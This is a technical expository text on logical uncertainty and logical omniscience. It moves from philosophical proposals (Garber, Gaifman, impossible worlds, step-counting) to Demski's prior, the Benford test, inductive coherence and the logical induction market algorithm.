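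This allows a credence of 0.1 about the digit, but it also allows people to miss even the simplest consequences of what they know. Hacking did not require them to know these consequences, because he thought any such requirement would lead back towards omniscience. He suggested that a fairer Dutch book, in which the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, could still constrain their credences. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, repeat Ellery Eells's objection that if the bookmaker shares all the bettor's blind spots, the bettor counts as rational as long as they have not noticed their own incoherence, however obvious it is.

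A puzzle about scientific evidence led Daniel Garber to the subject in 1983. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Clark Glymour had pointed out that Bayesians cannot treat the drift as evidence for the theory. If a scientist is already certain of the evidence e, conditioning on it leaves the credence in the theory T unchanged, just as conditioning on a theorem does for an ideal Bayesian.

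Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, blames logical omniscience for the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein learned that his theory implied what astronomers had already observed about Mercury. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this on first writing the theory down. Garber notes that if a scientist builds a theory to fit a known fact, the fit should not raise anyone's confidence further, which supports this diagnosis. Assuming omniscience is therefore not a harmless simplification in a theory of empirical learning, since scientists learn from old observations by working out what their theories imply.

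Garber's solution gives the agent a small language for the problem at hand and adds sentences of the form "T entails e". Garber treats each of these as a plain sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining", so the agent can have any credence in it and can later learn that it is true. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in T, and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that T entails the known drift if T is true and a 0.3 chance if T is false. The physicist's credence that T entails the drift is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. On discovering the entailment, the physicist raises the credence in T to 0.12/0.36, or one third. If the two chances had been equal, the discovery would not have changed the credence in T, and treating entailments as plain sentences does not by itself determine which figures are reasonable.

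The agent must still be certain of every tautology in the small language. Eells objected that some of these will be extremely complicated, so Garber has reduced the agent's omniscience without removing it. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss consequences because reasoning takes effort in any vocabulary, not because their vocabulary is small. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, doubts that the approach can solve even the problem of old evidence, and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory already can.

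Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal limits the sentences in a different way. As *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) summarises it, the agent has credences only in a finite set of sentences, and these credences need to agree only with deductions that stay inside the set. Gaifman's example is the mathematician Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it is not, so this belief, combined with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1. On Gaifman's account, Mersenne could be reasonable as long as the steps of the refutation lay outside his set. The choice of set therefore determines what the agent may doubt. The agent must be certain of a conclusion if the set contains every step of its proof, even a long one, but can doubt it if one crucial step is missing.

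### Impossible worlds and fragmented minds

Many philosophers represent a person's beliefs by the possible worlds they have not ruled out. The person believes a sentence if it is true in all of these worlds. Since a theorem is true in every possible world, the model implies that everyone believes every theorem. In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds, which seem possible to the person but break the laws of logic. If the distant digit of π is a 3, there may still be an impossible world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and the digit is a 7. The person's credence in a sentence is then the total probability of the worlds, possible or impossible, where the sentence is true.

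What the theory requires of an agent depends on which impossible worlds it allows. Some philosophers require these worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which rejects the rule that every sentence is either true or false. Skipper and Bjerring point out that the agent must then know all the consequences of the weaker logic, which no person does either. Others allow any collection of sentences as a world. An agent may then be certain that it is raining and certain that it is cold, yet have credence 0 that it is raining and cold.

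Skipper and Bjerring show that any world that obeys all the obvious rules of inference obeys all of logic, so there are no intermediate worlds that obey the obvious rules but break the difficult ones. Suppose A entails B by a long proof, and a world contains A but not B. Some line of the proof must be the first one missing from the world. The world contains the lines that this line depends on, so it breaks the rule that leads to the missing line. That rule is an obvious one, because every step of a proof is obvious.

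They conclude that the existing proposals either replace logical omniscience with another idealization, as Garber's small languages and the weaker logics do, or permit any nonsense, as Hacking's personal possibility and the unrestricted impossible worlds do.

Robert Stalnaker tried to avoid impossible worlds by modelling a person as having several separate belief states, or fragments, which guide behaviour in different situations. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea for credences. In their example, someone cannot think of an English word ending in "mt", but would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. They give the person a separate set of credences for each situation, so the information about "dreamt" is available for answering the question but not for finding the word.

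This explains forgetfulness well, but each fragment is still coherent, so the person knows every logical consequence of what it contains. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, prove that a person who knows all the premises and rules of a proof in one fragment also knows the conclusion there. Yet a chess player normally has the rules and the position in mind together and still cannot see who will win. The only evidence that the player's knowledge is split between fragments even then would be that the player does not know the answer.

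*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* instead looks for the limit in how the mind handles its information. It describes a machine that can check that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but cannot tell that the first entails the third. Real reasoners behave much like this. The article states that it does not yet have a full solution to the problem of omniscience.

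### Counting steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring's own account describes what an agent can work out rather than what it already knows. They measure an agent's ability by n, the number of inference steps it can perform. A sentence A n-entails B if the agent can derive B from A in at most n steps using a fixed list of rules. Suppose the only rule lets the agent infer either half of an "and" sentence. Then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B", which 1-entails A, but getting from the first sentence to A takes two steps. A chain of short inferences can therefore be too long for an agent that could make each one separately, so the account does not imply that an agent capable of short inferences is omniscient.

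The account allows unrestricted impossible worlds, so the agent's initial credences need not respect logical relations between sentences. Reasoning then adds to each impossible world some of the sentences that follow from its contents in n steps, without changing the world's probability. Suppose that worlds containing "it is raining" have a total probability of 0.7. The agent may start with credence 0 in "it is raining or snowing", but one step of reasoning can add this sentence to all those worlds and raise the credence to at least 0.7. The main theorem states that if A n-entails B and the agent has credence x in A, some n-step process of reasoning will give it credence of at least x in B. Similarly, the agent can become certain of any tautology that has a proof of n steps or fewer.

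Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that this account describes what agents can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every conclusion they can, because that would fill the mind with trivialities, and that a formal theory need not specify which inferences are worth drawing. This is a reasonable reply about the choice of inferences. But the account also places no condition on an agent's credences before it reasons, and very little on its credences afterwards. Reasoning adds sentences to worlds and never removes a world, so it can raise the credence in an ordinary sentence but cannot lower it. An agent with credence 0.9 in a sentence that it then refutes becomes certain of the negation and still has credence 0.9 in the sentence. The account avoids omniscience and describes limited ability well, but it is still open to the objection that it permits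 nonsense.

### Random theories of arithmetic

Computer scientists and logicians interested in AI approached the problem from the other end. They began with coherent credences in all the sentences of a mathematical language and then asked how a program could get closer and closer to them. Demski's construction is the simplest to describe. Applied to arithmetic, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
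2. Draw a sentence at random, using a procedure that makes short sentences more likely than long ones.
3. Add the sentence to the set if it is consistent with everything already there, and otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue for ever.

The credence in a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the set. In a restatement of the procedure, Hahn makes the chance of drawing a sentence φ proportional to 2^(−length(φ)). Suppose that the axioms do not settle a sentence A, that its negation is one symbol longer, and that no other sentence bears on A. Then A is twice as likely as its negation to be drawn first. Whichever is drawn first excludes the other, so the credence in A is 2/3.

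These credences are coherent. A theorem never contradicts anything in the set, so the procedure eventually draws it and keeps it, which gives it credence 1. If the set comes to exclude A, then not-A follows from what is already there and will eventually be added. Exactly one of A and not-A therefore ends up in the set, so their credences add up to 1. But like any coherent credences, the finished ones are omniscient, so they still rule out a credence of 0.1 about the distant digit of π.

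A computer also cannot carry out step 3 exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time and keeps the sentence if it finds none. It builds many random sets this way, searching a little longer each time, and counts how many contain A and how many contain not-A. Both counts start at one, so the first estimate is 1/2. As the searches get longer, undetected contradictions become rarer and the estimate approaches the true credence. Any uncertainty about π appears only in the estimates made before that limit.

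Demski mentions as a weakness that the finished credence in a general claim may not approach 1 as people check more of its instances. This can happen because a theory can include every checked instance and the negation of the generalization without contradiction. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recounts an example from Kurt Gödel, the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of π is not 0. Gödel thought the probability of this claim should approach 1 as people check larger values of n.

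Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted credences that can confirm generalizations. They studied a condition due to Gaifman, which for whole numbers requires that

P(every number has F) = the limit of P(0 has F, and 1 has F, … and n has F) as n grows

If the generalization starts with a credence above 0, its credence after n successful checks is P(every number has F) divided by P(the first n numbers have F). Under the condition, the second probability approaches the first as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1, as Gödel wanted. Hutter and colleagues proved that there are credences that meet this condition and their other requirements.

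In arithmetic, a coherent agent that satisfies Gaifman's condition must be certain of every truth, including those that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Calculation settles every simple equation between particular numbers, so the agent has credence 1 or 0 in each one. By Gaifman's condition, a generalization about such equations then has credence 1 if all its instances are true and 0 if any is false. The same argument extends step by step to more complicated sentences. No program can approach the resulting credences even in the limit, although Demski's program does approach the credences that he defines.

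Paul Christiano focused more on what a bounded reasoner can compute. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), his algorithm makes assigning and updating probabilities tractable by relaxing the requirement of logical consistency. The hard part was relaxing it without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn from evidence.

### Coherent only in the limit

A program approximates a coherent set of credences if its credence in each sentence φ on successive days, P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ) and so on, converges to the coherent value. This condition puts almost no constraint on the credences on any particular day. For example, a program might have credence 0.99 in each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π until it finishes calculating the digit after a billion years, and then switch to the right answer. If it treats every other calculation in the same way, and follows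 Demski's procedure for the sentences that no calculation settles, it is coherent in the limit. Yet its credences about the digit are useless until the calculation is finished, when a probability is no longer needed.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, considered requiring the program on day n to be certain of every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. This does not help, because the program can still assign any credence to a theorem until the day it finds the proof. A useful condition has to apply to sentences whose proofs the program has not yet found.

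It also has to apply to many sentences at once. MacFie points out that for a single mathematical question the best possible answer is simply the truth, and some very short program gives that answer by luck. One can judge a method of guessing only over a family of questions. Suppose that one in ten sentences in a family is true, and that a program gives the same credence p to all of them. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the average squared distance between the credence and the truth, which here is

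0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²

The score is 0.25 for p = 0.5, 0.1 for p = 0, and lowest, at 0.09, for p = 0.1. A program that cannot tell the true sentences from the false ones therefore does best by giving every sentence a credence equal to the fraction that are true.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turned this idea into a test. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit.

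Someone who must quickly estimate the probability that the n-th number begins with a 1 can hardly do better than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its credences in these sentences approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows. This limit is taken over a sequence of different sentences. In Demski's approximation, the program instead spends more and more time on the same sentence, and its credence in each sentence in the sequence converges to 0 or 1. The credence can converge this way without ever being 0.30103.

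A programmer could pass the test by simply writing 0.30103 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalised it to every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. In such a sequence, a share p of the sentences is provable, the rest are refutable, and no fast program can pick out a part of the sequence where the share is noticeably different. More exactly, suppose a program k bits long picks out some of the sentences, and a share r of the first m of these is provable. The definition requires that

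|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. With c = 1, a 10-bit program and a million sentences, the permitted gap is about 0.016. The formula comes from a theorem about how far the results of real coin tosses stray from their average. It allows longer programs more room because there are more of them, and some will find apparent patterns by chance.

The paper gives an algorithm that passes the general test. To judge a sentence, it searches for short programs that recognise the sentence, each of which defines a class of similar sentences. It counts how many earlier members of the class it can prove and how many it can refute. It then compares each candidate probability with these frequencies and with those in any narrower class that another short program can pick out. It chooses the probability that does best in its worst comparison. The algorithm makes precise the ordinary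 practice of asking how often similar claims have turned out true, and it includes the choice of what counts as similar in the calculation.

It is only a plausible conjecture that the sentences about powers of 3 behave like coin tosses. The algorithm was also not designed to be efficient. A more important gap concerns logical relations between sentences. The paper does not establish whether the algorithm's credence converges for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and it leaves open whether any program could pass the general test and also be coherent in the limit.

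### Inductive coherence

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented the 2016 work as splitting the problem in two. The first subproblem is to recognise how often similar claims are true, which the Benford test measures. The second is to recognise logical relations between claims. For example, if A implies B, then B deserves at least as much credence as A. *Inductive Coherence* deals with the second subproblem.

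Its definition concerns sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, in the sense that it reaches the n-th sentence in a time polynomial in n. Let Pₙ be the credences on day n. The program is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. Its credence in a plain contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence φₙ in a quickly written sequence provably implies the next, then Pₙ(φₙ) settles down to some value.
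3. If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ come from quickly written sequences, and for every n exactly one of the three is provably true, then Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

The program must assign a credence to the n-th sentence on day n, so it cannot wait for the proofs. Suppose a quickly written sequence consists entirely of theorems whose shortest proofs grow far too fast for anyone to keep up with. Let φₙ be the n-th theorem and let ψₙ and χₙ both be contradictions. Exactly one of the three is true, and the credence in a contradiction approaches 0, so Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The program must therefore use the pattern in the sequence to become confident of the theorems long before it could prove them individually. A program that has credence 0.99 in every possible answer until it has finished calculating would fail.

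The paper shows that such a program exists by changing one part of Demski's construction. The modified procedure draws random computer programs instead of random sentences, and adds everything a program writes to the set if the search finds no contradiction. Under Demski's procedure, the n-th theorem of a sequence may be long, and so unlikely to come up by day n. But a single short program writes the whole sequence, and its chance of being drawn does not shrink as n grows. Once it is drawn, all the theorems enter the set together. The computation on each day may still take exponential time or longer, so the result shows that a program can be inductively coherent, but not that such a program is practical. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* also argues that the modified credences lack the good properties of Solomonoff induction when handling observations of the world, though it acknowledges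 a gap in the argument.

Inductive coherence does not determine how much credence to give each possible value of a distant digit of π. Exactly one of the ten sentences about the digit is true, so for a sequence of such digits the ten credences must eventually add up to about 1. Credences of 0.1 in each value satisfy this, but so do 0.91 in a 7 and 0.01 in each of the others. The algorithm for the Benford test would give values near 0.1 if the digits of π have no pattern that a fast program can find, but nobody had shown that it respects logical relations in general. *Inductive Coherence* left open how to combine the two approaches. Garrabrant and colleagues later obtained both properties from a single condition, logical induction.

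## Logical induction: how the credences are set

Logical induction is a way of setting credences so that no fast betting program can win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it to require only that a computer can calculate the credences and that nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They proved that many other good properties follow from these requirements.

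The standard Dutch book argument requires logical omniscience, so Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it in two ways. The bookmaker must be a program that runs in polynomial time, and the reasoner is at fault only if such a program could win an unlimited amount while risking no more than a fixed sum. A single small loss, such as ten cents on one digit of π, is therefore not a fault.

### Theorems, prices and worlds

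The theory divides time into numbered days. Each day is a round of calculation, and later rounds may take much longer than earlier ones.

The deductive process is a program that lists more proved theorems each day. By day n it has listed a finite set of sentences, Dₙ. In the usual example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The reasoner's task is to give sensible credences to sentences not yet in the database.

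The reasoner's credences on day n form a list of prices, Pₙ, and the sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … is the market. Pₙ(φ) is both the credence in φ and the price at which anyone may buy or sell a share of φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. In the 2016 algorithm, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any day, so one can picture the market as a spreadsheet in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. Each sentence has its own cell, which separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with a long row of ones they have to count. The reasoner can leave the longer sentence at 0.5 until it has counted.

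Nobody knows yet what a share of an unproved sentence is worth, so the theory values it separately in each world that the theorems listed so far allow. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may break any law of arithmetic that the deductive process has not yet listed. A distant digit of π can therefore be 3 in some plausible worlds and 7 in others until the listed theorems settle it. These worlds resemble Hintikka's impossible worlds, except that they all obey propositional logic and the deductive process keeps ruling more of them out.

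Shares can gain a guaranteed minimum value even if nobody ever proves the underlying sentences. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Someone buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible world, and the shares are worthless there. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one sentence is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the buyer is at least $5 ahead.

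### Traders

A trader is a program that takes the number n and outputs a trading strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a set of formulas that give the number of shares of each sentence to buy, based on the prices through day n. A negative number means selling.

The formulas may contain prices and fractions, and may add them, multiply them, take the larger of two quantities, or divide by a quantity that is at least 1. For example, a trader might order

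max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ))

shares of some sentence on day 7. If φ cost 0.5 on day 6 and ψ costs 0.2 on day 7, this is an order for 0.3 of a share. All such formulas are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly. The rule "buy one share if the price is below 0.5, and otherwise sell one" is not continuous, because the order jumps at 0.5, so no trader can use it.

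Suppose a trader orders s(φ) shares of each sentence φ on day n. In a world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the value of the day's trading is the sum over all the sentences of

s(φ) × (W(φ) − Pₙ(φ))

If a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents, it pays a net 60 cents. In a world where φ is true and ψ is false, it gains $2.40. If φ is false and ψ is true, it loses $2.60.

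A trader can compare the prices of φ and "not not-φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the other, without knowing what φ means or whether it is true. In Solomonoff induction, by contrast, every program in the mixture predicts what will happen next. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that their method succeeds partly because of this difference, since each trader can correct one small inconsistency in the prices and ignore everything else.

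### The logical induction criterion

Let Tᵢ be a trader's purchases and sales on day i. To judge the trader, one adds up its trades to date and values the total in every world that is still plausible. Doing this for every day gives a set of numbers:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains grow without limit.

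A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable (polynomial-time) trader exploits it. A reasoner whose credences satisfy the criterion is a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the result as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that nobody can reliably beat the market because prices already reflect the available information.

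The limit on losses keeps the criterion from ruling out reasonable uncertainty. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms never settle stays at 0.5. After n days, a trader that buys one share a day has gained n/2 dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true and lost n/2 dollars in the worlds where it is false. Its possible losses grow as fast as its possible gains, so it does not exploit the market. A trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 and then 1,000, also fails to exploit the market, because each round puts more money at risk than the last.

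The gains, however, only have to be possible. Suppose the price of the same unsettled sentence converges to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but its number of shares grows without limit, and each share is worth $1 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. This trader exploits the market even though the sentence will never be proved and the shares will never pay out. A logical inductor therefore cannot let the price converge to 0.

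The logical induction criterion puts no condition on the credences of any particular day. A reasoner could have absurd credences for the first million days and still satisfy it, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in that time. Unlike the ordinary Dutch book argument, which applies to a single set of credences, this argument applies only to the whole infinite sequence.

### A sentence and its negation

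Suppose a reasoner keeps the price of φ at 0.3 and the price of not-φ at 0.5. A trader that buys one share of each pays 80 cents. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth exactly $1 and the trader gains 20 cents. If it does this every day, it has gained 0.2n dollars after n days in every plausible world. It never faces a loss and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. This strategy requires no information about φ and no proofs from the deductive process.

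A slightly more flexible trader shows that the two prices must approach a sum of 1. Let pₙ be the price of φ on day n and qₙ the price of not-φ. This trader buys 1 − pₙ − qₙ shares of each. At prices of 0.3 and 0.5 it buys 0.2 of a share of each, and at prices of 0.7 and 0.5 it sells 0.2 of a share of each. A full share of both costs pₙ + qₙ and is worth $1, so the trader's gain on day n is

(1 − pₙ − qₙ) × (1 − pₙ − qₙ) = (1 − pₙ − qₙ)²

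in every plausible world. A square is never negative, so the trader never loses. If the two prices missed a sum of 1 by 0.1 or more on infinitely many days, it would gain at least a cent on each of those days, and its total gain would have no limit. The same reasoning applies to any other gap, however small. The order is a continuous function of the prices and takes hardly any time to write down, so a logical inductor has to withstand this trader. It follows that pₙ + qₙ approaches 1 as n grows.

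This trader would make no trades at prices of 0.3 and 0.7, or at 0.9 and 0.1. Other traders enforce other relations, some of which depend on the deductive process. If two sentences exclude each other only because of some theorem, a trader can treat them as exclusive without risk only after the process has listed that theorem.

The argument relies on the rule that every plausible world makes exactly one of φ and not-φ true. As *market logic i* points out, the theory therefore assumes classical logic and gives no independent reason to prefer it or the form of probability that goes with it. An earlier draft had an explicit rule that let traders exchange a share of a sentence and a share of its negation for a dollar. Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, in which the two prices need not add up to 1. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the result for a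 reasoner who already accepts classical logic and wants to know how to assign credences before finishing the calculations.

### The algorithm

A criterion is of little use if no program can satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can, for any deductive process, by describing the program. On each day n it does four things:

1. It lists the first n traders.
2. It caps the amount that each trader can lose.
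3. It combines the capped traders into a single trader, giving less weight to those later in the list.
4. It finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm's first step uses a list of every pair of a program and a polynomial f. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it places no order that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in this list.

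For the second step, the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy places the same orders as the original until an order could use up the copy's budget in some plausible world. It then shrinks that order, if necessary, so that the worst possible loss equals the budget, and stops trading. Suppose a copy with a budget of $5 could already have lost $3, and its next order could lose another $4 in the same world. It halves the order and stops. The algorithm cannot determine in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. But a trader that exploits the market by definition has a limit on its possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly like the original.

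The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which means that the combined trader places that fraction of its orders. The weights add up to 1. No copy can lose more than its budget, so the most that the combined trader can lose is

Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = 2

dollars, where the sum runs over all traders k and all budgets b. If any copy could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, since it receives a fixed share of that copy's gains and can lose at most $2 on the others. It would then exploit the market itself. The algorithm therefore has to defeat only one trader.

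(There are infinitely many budgets, but the program can still finish the calculation. By day n the first n traders can have lost only so much, and all copies with budgets above that amount place identical orders, so the program can add their weights together.)

In the fourth step, the algorithm chooses prices for day n at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The trader's total gains therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. It does not exploit the market, so no polynomial-time trader does either.

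The same figures limit what each trader can win. If trader k never risks as much as b dollars, its gains from day k onwards cannot exceed 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, because larger gains would push the combined trader's gains above $1. The limit is $96 for the third trader if its budget is $2, and about 4 × 10^33 dollars for the hundredth trader if its budget is $10. The guarantee covers every trader in the list, but it allows the market to lose enormous sums to all except the first few.

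The theorems affect the prices only through the budgets. Suppose a sentence's price stays at 0.5, some trader buys a share every day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. By then the trader has made 99 purchases and put $49.50 at risk. Its copies with budgets of $49 or less have stopped trading. The copies with larger budgets are still buying, and because no remaining plausible world makes the sentence false, they can keep gaining 50 cents a day for ever. Meanwhile, copies of traders that sold the sentence have been running out of money. If the price stayed at 0.5, the combined trader would gain more than it is allowed, so the price has to rise towards 1.

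The program's only information about mathematics is a stream of statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", where the numbers refer to a numbered list of the basic sentences of arithmetic. If the same program were connected to a theorem prover for set theory instead, it would form credences about sets.

### Finding the prices

In the fourth step, the algorithm has to choose prices in view of the combined trader's orders, which depend on the prices. This looks circular, but the algorithm can do it because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

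For example, a single trader might bet on one sentence by buying 0.5 − p shares when the price is p. At a price of 0.3, it buys 0.2 of a share and would gain 14 cents if the sentence were true. At a price of 0.8, it sells 0.3 of a share and would gain 24 cents if the sentence were false. The algorithm sets the price at 0.5, because the trader does not trade at that price and so cannot gain in any world.

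To find such a price in general, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment rule. The rule adds the number of shares ordered to the price, and then replaces any result above 1 by 1 and any result below 0 by 0:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + shares ordered at p))

A fixed point is a price that the rule leaves unchanged. For the trader above, p + (0.5 − p) = 0.5 whatever p is, so the fixed point is 0.5. At any fixed point, one of three things must be true:

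- The trader orders nothing.
- The price is 1 and the trader buys, paying $1 for something worth at most $1.
- The price is 0 and the trader sells, receiving nothing for something that may cost it $1.

The trader cannot gain in any of these cases.

With many sentences, a full set of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The adjustment rule is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so suitable prices always exist. With one sentence, the theorem means that an unbroken curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

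Without continuity there may be no suitable price. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. If the price is 0.49, it gains 51 cents if the sentence is true. If the price is 0.5, it gains 50 cents if the sentence is false. At every price there is some world in which it gains at least half a dollar. A continuous trader can come close to this behaviour by ordering 100 × (0.5 − p) shares, so that it buys a full share at 0.49 and sells a full share at 0.51. But it does nothing at 0.5, so the algorithm can choose that price. The restriction only prevents traders from reacting to arbitrarily small differences in price.

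Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it, and the exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down. The algorithm therefore goes through all finite lists of fractional prices in turn. For each list, it calculates the combined trader's gain in every relevant world, and it stops at the first list for which the gain never exceeds 2^(−n). The search always ends because, by continuity, any prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound.

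### Why one market can withstand every efficient trader

No polynomial-time trader can exploit the market, because the market's program uses far more computation than any of them. On day n it runs the first n traders before setting the prices. Each trader's running time is bounded by some fixed power of n, perhaps the hundredth, while the market's running time eventually outgrows every fixed power.

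Any such program could be exploited by traders with as much computing power as it has. For each n, there is an arithmetical sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) is less than 0.5. A trader with enough time could run the market's own program to compute the price of χₙ in advance, and so determine whether χₙ is true. If the price will be below 0.5, the trader buys a share that is certain to pay $1. Otherwise it sells a share that is certain to pay nothing. Either way it gains at least 50 cents. If it waits to trade again until the deductive process has settled the last such sentence it traded, it never risks more than $1, so it exploits the market. Continuity does not prevent this, because the trader has already computed the price and can order a fixed number of shares.

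Therefore, some computable trader can exploit any given computable market, at least when the axioms are strong enough to describe programs. A logical inductor over such axioms also cannot calculate all its prices in polynomial time, since a polynomial-time trader could then exploit it in the same way. To be safe from a whole class of opponents in this way, a reasoner must do more computation than any of them.

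### Svozil's countermarkets

This result is easy to confuse with a recent one about trading programs. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows how to construct, for any given trading program, a sequence of prices on which that program never makes a profit. The program chooses its holding of a single asset from the prices so far. It has no limit on its running time, but must always return an exact fraction. The construction uses the program's code to compute each holding, then moves the price by a fixed percentage in the opposite direction.

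In Svozil's example, the price starts at 100 and rises or falls by 10% at each step. The trader first holds one unit and loses 10 when the price falls to 90. The trader then sells one borrowed unit, hoping for a further fall, and loses 9 when the price rises to 99. Finally, the trader holds nothing and so gains nothing when the price rises to 108.9.

The two results differ in the order of "every" and "some". Svozil shows that for every trader there is some market that defeats it, while Garrabrant and colleagues show that there is a single market that defeats every polynomial-time trader. A different trader that knows the program generating the prices in one of Svozil's countermarkets can bet everything on each move and, in the model Svozil uses for this, double its money every time. No sequence of prices could make every trader lose, because a trader that always holds the asset and one that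 always bets against it cannot both lose on the same move. A logical inductor only has to stop traders from winning without limit, which is a weaker requirement than making them lose.

Like Svozil's construction, the 2016 algorithm tailors its prices to a single trader, but that trader is a mixture of all the efficient ones. The prices therefore have to leave no lasting profit for any efficient strategy, including strategies that use true patterns in mathematics. This is why they can serve as credences, whereas a countermarket's prices depend only on the choices of one program, which may be foolish.

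### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a figure for the algorithm's running time. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices, which their definitions leave open. They chose the definitions to make the proofs clear rather than the program fast, and they describe the result as having "abysmal runtime".

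Suppose the combined trader's orders on some day involve 100 sentences. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways of making them true or false, and the algorithm has to check which of these are plausible and what the trader would gain in each. It also has to search for prices. Even if it tried only multiples of 0.1, there would be 11^100 combinations, or about 10^104, and real runs would need much finer prices because the permitted gain halves every day. Unlike AIXI, the algorithm can run on a computer, and programmers have implemented it in Python. But it is useful for studying the theory, not for assigning credences to conjectures.

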